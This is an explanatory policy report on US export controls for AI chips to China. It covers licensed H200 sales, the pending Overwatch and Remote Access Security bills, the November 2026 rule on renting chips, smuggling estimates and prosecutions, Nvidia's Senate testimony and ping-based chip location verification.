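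Deliveries appear to have picked up in the autumn, judging by Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation data-centre products, which include the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that would be 80,000 chips, or 9% of the number BIS had approved for both companies. A 25% tariff on the full amount would be $600 million. The actual sum is unclear and may well be lower, because customs officers charge the tariff on the value at import, not on the price the Chinese customer pays.

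On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. According to Reuters, she did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Huang had resigned on 12 November and returned on 23 November, according to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026).

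### The AI Overwatch Act

BIS can rewrite its January rule at any time. The AI Overwatch Act, led by Senator Jim Banks, would put some of the limits into statute. If the President signed it at the end of December 2026, its 18-month ban on Blackwell-class sales would last until at least the middle of 2028.

The ban would go further than BIS's existing presumption of denial for Blackwell chips, which leaves the administration free to make exceptions. In August 2025 Trump said he might allow sales of a weakened Blackwell, which the Act would prevent during the ban. The H200 is well below Blackwell's level, so the ban would apparently leave the January rule's route open.

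*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the defence bill would also give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. The version of the Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026 modelled its procedure on the one for arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress before issuing a licence, and Congress would have 30 days to block the sale with a joint resolution.

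If the final text keeps this procedure, Congress will find it hard to block a sale, because a joint resolution needs the President's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him. Advance notice would still let members of Congress learn of a sale of 75,000 chips before it happened, whereas the public learned of the approvals in the May tables six months later.

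Senator Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), but Democrats then blocked the bill because of the war in Iran. The House passed its own version of the bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Most Democrats opposed that version because of the war too, as Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, so the vote is weak evidence of how much support chip controls have.

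The chip measures gained support in the autumn, after revelations about Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore. US prosecutors are examining whether Megaspeed took part in smuggling, which the company denies. The Business Times reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed in early December to include the three export control bills. The House's final text came out on 8 December.

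As of 9 December 2026, both chambers of Congress still had to vote on that text before it could go to Trump. His White House had backed Nvidia's campaign against a similar measure a year earlier. He vetoed an earlier defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within ten days.

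## May Chinese companies rent the chips in other countries?

Yes, but since 19 November 2026 a data centre has needed a BIS licence for the chips involved if it gives companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H200s. Before then, a Chinese developer could legally rent much larger clusters abroad, including Blackwell chips that it had almost no chance of buying.

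### Why renting was not an export

Export law covers software and technical information as well as chips. When a Chinese company rents a server in Malaysia, the chips stay in Malaysia, and the provider hands over no software or technical information.

BIS took this view as early as January 2009, when it issued an advisory opinion that a company providing computing capacity is not the exporter of whatever its customers produce with it. In 2014 it added that letting customers use a program on the provider's server, without downloading it, is not an export of the software. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), these opinions answered particular sets of facts, and BIS never intended them as complete rules for cloud computing. Wise's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*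 (2026) reports that cloud companies have nevertheless relied on them for nearly twenty years.

BIS left the opinions in place when it restricted chip shipments in October 2022, so a Chinese developer could no longer import an A100 but could still rent one in Singapore or California. Some rentals could still require a licence under the "catch-all" controls, which cover almost any item if the supplier knows it will serve certain purposes, such as building weapons of mass destruction. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that BIS had warned that remote access could trigger these controls. But most customers rent chips for ordinary commercial work.

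One supplier was Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for suspected smuggling. It provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Megaspeed denies the smuggling allegation, which is about chips that may have gone on to China. Renting out lawfully bought chips that stayed in Malaysia was legal.

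In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data for an AI model. Their company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 2,400 chips. If they were H100s, that is about three times as many as a data centre may now provide without a licence.

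The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule was also meant to limit such access, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) mentions.

### Subsidiaries and the May 2026 guidance

The headquarters test has covered purchases by foreign subsidiaries of Chinese groups since November 2023, but in 2025 many exporters were unsure whether it still applied. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved part of the requirement to another section of the regulations. When BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule, some companies concluded that it had also dropped the older requirement.

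BIS took a year to correct them. On 31 May 2026 it said in guidance that the 2023 requirement had been in force all along, including for Chinese-owned buyers in places such as Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia. BIS also pointed exporters to its procedure for reporting their own violations. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) says this may mean BIS expects companies to review past sales.

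BIS was more lenient with data centres. Genuine operators that already had such chips and were otherwise following the rules could keep using and servicing them until further notice.

The guidance covered who receives the chips, so it did little to restrict renting. A Chinese group's Malaysian subsidiary could not buy 10,000 H200s without a licence, but an independent Malaysian company could buy them and rent them all to that subsidiary, giving the group the same computing power.

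### The Remote Access Security Act

Members of Congress had been trying to close this gap since 2024, when the House passed a first version of the Remote Access Security Act and the Senate let it lapse. Representative Michael Lawler reintroduced the bill in April 2025. He told Congress that China could "access our tech through the cloud". The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. David McCormick, who leads the Senate version with Ron Wyden, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model on rented chips.

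The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the US Congress, would let BIS regulate remote access, defined as a foreign person's access, over a network and from another location, to an item under US jurisdiction. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that the use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. A company could break the rules through negligence, but the standard for criminal liability would stay the same.

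The definition covers far more than accelerators. BIS could apply it to engineering software that customers use over the internet, for example. But the Act would not restrict anything by itself, because BIS would still have to decide which items and users need a licence. The Senate version shows the intended targets more clearly, mentioning the training of AI models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations or surveillance that undermines human rights.

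In June 2026 Lawler tried to attach the Act to the annual defence bill with his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The House's final text includes three export control bills, but not the Act.

### How the November 2026 rule works

BIS's November rule regulates renting without the Act. It requires a licence for the chips, over which BIS has authority, rather than for the rental. The rule treats large-scale renting to Chinese companies as a use of the chips that triggers this requirement, much as work on a Chinese supercomputer does.

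Suppose a supplier is about to ship 2,000 H200s to a Japanese-owned data centre near Tokyo and knows that a Chinese developer has reserved 1,000 of them. Those 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of 15.8 million, so the supplier needs a licence. It would not need one if the developer had reserved 500.

The requirement depends on what the supplier knows when it ships the chips. Since "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, a supplier could violate the requirement if the data centre had told its investors about a big Chinese customer and the supplier had never asked. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. Indirect access also counts, so an operator can't avoid the rule by renting to a Singaporean broker that passes the capacity on to a company in Shanghai.

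If the data centre takes on a Chinese customer a year after the chips are delivered, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the change must get a licence. Although the chips don't move, American export regulations count a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer, which BIS can control. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule applies even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original sale. It also applies to American chips inside foreign-made servers, however small a part of the server they are.

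BIS will review applications case by case. Oddly, Chinese companies outside China still face a presumption of denial if they want to buy the same chips themselves.

The rule appears not to cover chips in American data centres, because they are never exported. The Remote Access Security Act would cover them. For now, a Chinese company that needs more than the limit may find it legally simpler to rent chips in Texas than in Malaysia, a result Congress is unlikely to have intended.

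### How much is 12 million TPP?

An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit equals 758 of them. Each Blackwell chip in Nvidia's GB200 racks does about 5,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 40,000. A rack of 72 chips has a TPP of 2.88 million, so four racks are within the limit and a fifth would exceed it.

The limit is very low for training the largest models. The hypothetical trillion-parameter model from the start of this report would take more than 12 years to train on 758 H200s. But the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3, a well-known model from December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which would be about five months on 758 H200s. The same number of chips could also run about fifty copies of the trillion-parameter model at once, each serving many users. BIS said it wanted to keep Chinese companies from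 both training and running advanced models, but the limit restricts training much more than running.

TPP also measures speed, not the total amount of work. A customer that rents 3,000 H200s for a week is well over the limit, while one that rents 700 for a year stays under it and gets twelve times as much computation.

BIS also adds up the capacity of "linked data centres", which are sites that an operator has connected to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator with three linked sites, each giving Chinese companies access to 300 H200s, would provide a total of 14.2 million TPP and need a licence. Without this provision, it could divide a large cluster among neighbouring buildings and count each one separately.

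### Exemptions and existing customers

Commercial recommender systems are exempt. Online shops use these programs to choose which products to show a customer, and social media companies use them to choose the next video. BIS said they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters to Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which have many customers outside China and want to serve them from nearby data centres.

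The exemption depends on how a company uses the chips, which is hard to check. The same chips can rank videos or train a language model, and an operator that rents out whole servers often can't see which programs its customers run. A company could use some of its rented capacity for training and report that all of it was used for recommendation.

Data centres that already provided more than the limit before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after its effective date, to get a licence. Applying by then is not enough, so they depend on how quickly BIS and the other departments decide. The public comment period ends on 19 January, which leaves BIS less than a month to change the rule before the deadline.

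An operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". This threat is unusual, because breaking an export rule normally leads to a fine or prosecution. The reason is probably that BIS has weaker authority here. If an operator bought its chips legally and still serves the same customer in the same way, it is hard to identify anything it has exported or transferred since November. BIS can still refuse to let it have more chips.

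### The licence requirement for five countries

A separate part of the rule requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who the data centre's customers are. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

BIS excludes American-owned companies from the rule and in return wants monthly reports on shipments to them, according to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). An American cloud company can therefore expand its data centre in Malaysia without applying for a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply and wait for a decision. BIS justifies the difference by the risk of diversion, and it probably does find American companies easier to supervise, but the exclusion also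 gives them a commercial advantage.

It does not let them rent unlimited capacity to Chinese companies, because the 12 million limit applies to data centres of any ownership outside the United States. The table shows when a shipment of 2,000 H200s would need a licence:

| Data centre | No Chinese customers | 1,000 H200s for a Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|
| American-owned, in Malaysia | No, but reports required | Yes |
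| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese-owned, in Japan | No | Yes |
| Chinese-owned, in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |

BIS also wants other governments to help. Besides the measures against countries that tolerate evasion, it has said it may downgrade those countries' status in the export control system and put foreigners involved in the evasion on the Entity List.

### Is renting as dangerous as owning?

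The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". It reasons that a rented chip does the same calculations as one in the customer's own building, and that a model trained on it could help the Chinese military just as much. In the bureau's view, a company that cannot have the chips without a licence should not get the same computing power over a network.

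This is hard to dispute as far as the finished model is concerned, but the two arrangements give the American government different amounts of leverage. An operator can cut off a rental customer within minutes, whereas the government can't take back an H200 that is already in Shenzhen. The customer also leaves its data on the operator's machines and has no hardware left when the contract ends. An official who worries mainly about a future crisis with China could reasonably prefer rentals to sales.

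The limit is also hard to reconcile with the sales BIS has approved. BIS cleared several Chinese companies to buy 75,000 H200s each for use inside China, about a hundred times the number a Malaysian data centre can rent out without a licence. The rule makes more sense for Blackwell chips, because BIS does not normally license those for China and foreign data centres were the main legal way for Chinese developers to use them.

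### Objections from operators and lawyers

Operators with several sites have to work out which count as linked. Nearly all cloud companies connect their data centres, if only to make backup copies, so on a broad reading the limit could apply to an operator's whole international network. The wording about a unified whole suggests a narrower reading. Morrison Foerster advise operators to consider separating the capacity they offer Chinese customers from the rest, and regard the limit and the method of adding up sites as key issues for the public comments.

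It is also unclear whether the capacity of unrelated customers is added together. In its explanation of the rule, BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and elsewhere to "companies". Two Chinese start-ups with 500 H200s each would exceed the limit only if their capacity were combined. A cautious operator will combine it, and then has to check even its smaller customers, because any of them could take the total past 12 million.

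A customer's ownership can be hard to check. Many private companies don't publish their shareholders. A start-up registered in Singapore may have Chinese founders, investors in several countries and most of its engineers in Beijing, so deciding where its headquarters are takes judgement. A large cloud company can hire lawyers for this, but a new data centre operator in Thailand may find it easier to turn away any customer that seems Chinese, including those the rule doesn't cover.

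Lawyers at Morrison Foerster also object that BIS made "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of older data centres that served Chinese companies. If BIS treated ordinary rentals from before November as violations, operators could be penalised for a practice they had considered legal since 2009. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) states that American export controls did not previously bar data centres from providing this kind of access.

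The lawyers seem to have the better argument about ordinary rentals. BIS presents the control as new and gives existing operators time to get a licence, which would make little sense if they had already needed one. An operator that knowingly served a weapons programme, or bought its chips on behalf of a Chinese parent company, has a much weaker case.

Some people are also uneasy that the rule came from the Treasury and the National Security Council rather than from BIS. A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

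The rule came out during a dispute between two cabinet members. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, ABC News reported. BIS issued the rule under its own name, so who wrote it probably doesn't affect its validity. But BIS's staff now have to answer exporters' questions and decide applications using definitions that other people wrote.

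### Staying below the limit, and what enforcement would need

The rule does not cap how much computing power a Chinese company may rent worldwide. A customer could split its work among several unrelated operators, each of which stays below 12 million TPP and may know nothing about the others. This would hinder the training of one large model, because distant clusters exchange intermediate results slowly, but it would matter much less for running finished models or for the many smaller experiments that developers do before a big training run.

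To notice this, BIS would have to compare different operators' customer lists and recognise that two companies with different names have the same parent. It would also need usage records showing how many chips each customer could use at a given time. Operators already have most of this information because they need it for billing, though a bill may name a broker instead of the real customer.

American cloud companies would find it hard to refuse BIS their records. To get records from an operator in Malaysia or Brazil, BIS may need the local government's help, and its agents normally can't inspect a foreign data centre without that government's consent. BIS's strongest means of pressure is its control over the supply of future chips, which works well on an operator that plans to buy new accelerators every two years but much less well on a company set up to serve a single customer and then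 close.

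## How do restricted chips reach China, and who is responsible for stopping them?

Most of the known smuggling cases began with a sale that looked lawful. A company outside China ordered servers containing Nvidia chips and gave a false or incomplete account of who would use them, and the servers then went to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s had reached China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. American law punishes sellers who know about diversion or deliberately avoid finding out, but it usually allows them to rely on what their customers tell them.

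### Where a seller loses sight of its chips

Nvidia sells many of its accelerators to companies that build servers, such as Super Micro Computer and Dell. The server maker sells the servers to a distributor or a data centre operator, and the operator may rent them to someone else. Each company mainly knows its own buyer. A server maker has the purchaser's name, a delivery address and a statement of who will use the machines. If the purchaser later resells them, the server maker and Nvidia may not find out.

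Invoices can also be a poor guide to where chips are. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia billed $23.7 billion of sales, 18% of its revenue, to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2% there, according to the commentary *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). Nvidia said customers used Singapore to centralise their invoicing. Multinational companies often do this, and it does not prove smuggling.

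The trade is fairly open inside China, because selling the chips there isn't illegal. Epoch AI cites a New York Times report from August 2024 that found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips. One vendor told the newspaper that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Resale prices can be one and a half to two times what the server maker charged.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

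Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. One method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) used it to estimate that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have provided about 10% of the computing power for training that China acquired that year.

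Epoch AI used the same approach for one half of its estimate. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The middle of those ranges, on a logarithmic scale, is about 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which would raise that to almost 150,000.

The other half starts with public allegations from 2024 and 2025 that chips left the legal supply chain. These chips add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same 8-bit speed). Epoch AI lowers this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling.

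The last step, adjusting for smuggling that goes undetected, affects the estimate most. If, for example, 150,000 H100-equivalents remain after the reduction, the true total would be 600,000 with a quarter of all smuggling coming to light, 1.5 million with a tenth, and less than 190,000 with 80%. Epoch AI treats rates from 10% to 80% as plausible (a footnote gives 60% as the upper end) and based its central figure of 25% partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. It is hard to know whether chip smugglers are caught about as often as tax evaders.

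The public estimates are:

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates roughly agree, but that is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also make up 89% of the total in Epoch AI's list of allegations, and neither has gone to trial.

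Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page. Smuggling would explain the gap, since exporters have a reason to hide the shipments from the authorities that Chinese importers lack. But two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, and the category includes ordinary servers. If the whole gap were smuggled accelerators at about $31,000 each, it would represent roughly 100,000 chips.

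Even the low end of Epoch AI's range is several times the roughly 80,000 licensed chips that Nvidia may have delivered to China in the autumn of 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that smuggling supplied about a third of the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025. Both figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### The main prosecutions

The cases range from a few hundred chips to billions of dollars' worth of servers:

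| Case | Announced | Alleged goods | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three men in Singapore | February 2025 | About $390 million of servers | Fraud charges |
| ALX Solutions, California | August 2025 | About 1,600 H100s | Charges against two people |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | November 2025 | 400 A100s | Charges against four people |
| Hao Global, Texas | December 2025 | $160 million of H100s and H200s | Guilty pleas by the company and its owner |
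| Super Micro servers, New York | March 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers | One guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, two fugitives |

The sums include goods that never reached China. In the Texas case, for example, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips as having arrived, based on the plea deal.

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, one of its sales managers; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The prosecutors allege that the men arranged the sale of about $2.5 billion of servers to a pass-through company, which sent most of them on to China. Servers worth $510 million allegedly went there within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

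Prosecutors say the defendants set up dummy servers to show inspectors once the real ones were gone. They also accuse Liaw of pressing Super Micro's compliance staff to "speed up their compliance review" after the staff had raised concerns about suspicious purchases (Gulf News, *Nvidia chip diversion*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, and Chang is a fugitive. Super Micro has said that it is cooperating and that the alleged conduct broke its own rules.

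Prosecutors say the pass-through company had nowhere to store or use so many servers, a warning sign that took no intelligence work to notice. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, or 10,000 servers with eight chips each. Running them would take more than 100 megawatts, about as much as a small power station produces. A seller could have asked for the data centre's address and electricity contract.

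If the allegations are true, however, the compliance department might have failed even if it had asked better questions, because one of the company's founders was working against it. According to Epoch AI, BIS had put a hold on shipments to the pass-through company long before the indictment, so at least some officials were suspicious.

### The Megaspeed investigation

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a new version of the indictment. It adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company, and links the scheme to Megaspeed, the cloud company in Singapore. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao used his companies as a front for server orders meant for Megaspeed and customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military. One of those companies develops parts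 for Chinese missiles and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Prosecutors believe Shao is in China.

Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed itself, but they describe it as a company that "purports to provide legitimate cloud computing services" while helping to divert chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is conducting an internal investigation.

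Megaspeed began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company and grew very quickly from 2023. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including at least 136,000 GPUs. When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI based its Megaspeed figure on the missing 50,000. They could be in China, but they could also have been in warehouses or on their way to a data centre, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled.

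The Commerce Department started investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia put it on a no-sale list in June 2025. Prosecutors say that in July 2025 Liaw wrote to Shao, "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?" If those servers were for Megaspeed, Nvidia's ban had done little except cause the order to be placed under another name.

The December allegations also mean that the smuggling estimates may count some chips twice. Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and the Super Micro case as separate because it understood that Megaspeed got its hardware from other suppliers. The numbers may still not overlap, since the 50,000 figure is based on Megaspeed's own imports and Shao allegedly ordered through other companies. It will take evidence from a trial to determine whether they do.

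### What Huang told the Senate

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes and said that buyers monitored themselves carefully. By then American newspapers had been reporting on chip smuggling for a year, Singapore had charged three men, and the Commerce Department was looking into Megaspeed. Prosecutors allege that half a billion dollars' worth of servers was moving to China in those same weeks.

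On 3 December 2026, Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee. Its chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether Megaspeed or anyone else was smuggling chips. Huang answered that, "regretfully", he did believe people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips inside, according to the edited transcript (Decoding Fox News, 2026, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing*). He said the supply chain was complicated and vast, with "sources of leakages".

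Huang conceded much less about Megaspeed. He said Nvidia had visited Megaspeed's sites, compared the equipment there with what Nvidia had shipped, and found no evidence to support the claims. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked whether Nvidia had also checked Megaspeed's affiliates. "We are learning about the affiliates through media reports, just as you are," Huang replied, and he promised to find out more, according to Decoding Fox News's transcript of the second hour of the hearing.

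The two answers are consistent, but together they reflect badly on Nvidia. An inventory of Megaspeed's data centres can't reveal servers that somebody else bought for it, and prosecutors alleged five days later that somebody had made such purchases. Nvidia had also sold to the company for years, and had banned it 18 months earlier, without finding out who its affiliates were.

The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of lying about smuggling to protect his sales. In March she and the Republican senator Jim Banks had already asked Commerce to investigate whether his remarks had misled officials deciding on licences for China, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 6 December that the Justice Department had no evidence that Huang had broken the law.

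Huang's affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence, matters mainly because it might have helped the company get chips. She reportedly told customers that her connections at Nvidia guaranteed her supply. He called this boasting and said his business team had managed the account. He testified that the affair began in late 2024, so it would not explain Megaspeed's rise in 2023. Prosecutors have not accused her of wrongdoing.

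The affair also turned a technical issue into a political one. Huang resigned over it in November and was back within two weeks. House committees questioned him for more than 11 hours on 1 December and questioned Nvidia's general counsel the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due before the Senate committee on 17 December, and the committee has authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't come, as Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing*. Trump wrote during the hearing that the investigation should be tough but that Huang should be free to carry on if it found nothing important, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026).

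### What does a seller have to know?

An exporter that ships a restricted chip to China without a licence breaks the rules even if it made an honest mistake, and BIS can fine it. If the exporter instead sells the chip lawfully to a company in Singapore and that company sends it on to China, the exporter is generally liable only if it knew, though export law defines knowledge broadly. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must also prove that the violation was wilful, and the maximum sentence is 20 years in prison.

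BIS tells exporters to look out for "red flags" and to resolve them before shipping. In May 2025 it published a list of red flags for AI chips, including a data centre that can't show it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips. But its general guidance says a seller has no duty to check whether a customer is telling the truth unless there is a red flag or a specific rule requires it, so sellers have little legal reason to go looking for warning signs.

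Nvidia's defence relies on this distinction. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed that Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". This claim is about what Nvidia believed, so it could be true even if a large share of Megaspeed's chips had gone to Shanghai. He added that no company could stop smuggling alone. By the time he testified, Nvidia had created posts for a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, and introduced Fleet Intelligence, software to help detect diversion.

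This defence has some merit. Nvidia has no contract with many of the people who end up using its chips, and a server maker may reasonably object to giving its customer list to a supplier. Nvidia also can't search a warehouse in Malaysia or order a bank to disclose who paid for a shipment.

Critics answer that Nvidia's chips were so scarce that it could have required customers to prove where their last delivery was before sending the next. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* argues that the company grew by selling to everyone and never needed to know where its chips ended up. Nvidia earns the same on a chip whether it stays in Malaysia or goes to China, so it had no commercial reason to check.

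The critics are more convincing when they argue that Nvidia should have investigated than when they allege deliberate wrongdoing. The public evidence shows that by May 2025 Nvidia's managers had good reason to investigate, and that Huang instead told the public there was nothing to find. It does not show that the managers knew of particular diversions. In the Super Micro case, by contrast, prosecutors say the defendants organised the diversion themselves.

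### Does BIS have the means to enforce the rules?

Congress gave BIS about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million the year before. The hardware that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported cost almost twenty times BIS's 2026 budget. BIS has had between 500 and 600 employees in recent years, who handle every kind of controlled export, including machine tools, aircraft parts and chemicals. In 2024, one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

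Such an officer would need a long time to check one large customer thoroughly. If Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs were in servers with eight chips each, the officer would have to find 17,000 machines. Counting them would not be enough, given the alleged use of dummy servers, so someone would have to compare serial numbers or switch the machines on. By the time BIS had the local government's consent for a visit, the equipment could have moved.

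BIS investigates smuggling with other agencies, including the FBI and the Justice Department in the New York case. Messages and bank records from one arrest can reveal years of earlier shipments, which helps to punish smugglers, but the chips stay in China. Two years passed between the start of the Commerce Department's Megaspeed inquiry and the indictment that describes the company's alleged role, long enough for Nvidia to bring out a new generation of chips.

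Warren told the committee that Commerce had reportedly "muzzled investigators who were looking into Megaspeed", an allegation Lutnick will probably face again on 17 December. If so, a larger budget would not have solved the problem. Even if investigators were not muzzled, a bureau with one officer for the region had little chance of checking where the servers went, which is why members of Congress want chips to have built-in features that help check their location.

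## Can a chip prove where it is?

A chip can prove only roughly where it is. By answering a trusted server's message faster than a distant chip could, it can prove that it is near the server, which is often enough to rule out China. This doesn't show which building the chip is in or who is using it. The Chip Security Act, which is part of the House's final defence bill of December 2026, would require checks against diversion for AI chips sold abroad. Under earlier versions, exporters could use this method or others, such as audits. The chipmakers' trade association has called the technology "potentially infeasible", but a congressman says Nvidia told him privately that it could be done.

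### How a reply time limits distance

Engineers call a short message that tests the connection to another computer a "ping". Ping-based location verification adds a timer and a digital signature. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key, a long number that should never leave the chip, and keeps a matching public key that can check signatures but not produce them. Whoever does the checking runs a trusted server at a known place. The check has four steps:

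1. The server picks a random number, sends it to the chip and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the timer and uses the public key to confirm that this particular chip produced the signature.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The number has to be random so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The server does all the timing, so an owner gains nothing by changing the chip's clock.

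Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so the distance limit is half of that for each millisecond of the round trip:

maximum distance in kilometres ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose a server in Singapore queries a chip and gets a reply after 5 milliseconds. If the signals travelled through optical fibre, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Radio signals are faster, at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, but they would only raise the limit to 750 kilometres. The chip therefore can't be in mainland China, which is about 2,200 kilometres from Singapore at its closest; a reply from there would take at least 22 milliseconds over fibre. But the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from Singapore, so the reply doesn't prove that it is in the data centre named on the export licence.

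Delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so a fast reply can rule out distant locations. Cables take indirect routes, network equipment takes time to forward messages, and the chip takes time to sign its reply. A reply after 40 milliseconds could come from Shanghai or from a chip in Singapore with a poor connection. The server can reduce some of these delays by repeating the test and using the fastest reply, but a slow result still doesn't prove that the chip is far away.

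The test is harder to pass near the Chinese border. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from it, so a server there would need to receive the chip's reply within about a millisecond to show that the chip is not in China.

*The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the campaign group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, puts the method's accuracy at about 50 miles (80 kilometres). To achieve that with one server, the chip would have to sign and return its reply within 0.8 milliseconds. Several servers in different directions can narrow the area further, because the chip has to be within the distance limit of each one. The group says the method needs only a software update and that working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's newer chips can already sign a report on their own configuration, a feature called remote attestation. Cloud companies use it to show customers that nobody has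 tampered with a machine.

### What the check would miss

The method works only if the key stays secret, because anyone who copied it could answer in the chip's place from somewhere else. The software that handles the key and the server that does the timing also have to be trustworthy. Manufacturers can make such attacks expensive, but a smuggler who owns the chip has plenty of time to examine it. A working prototype doesn't show how well the protection would resist them.

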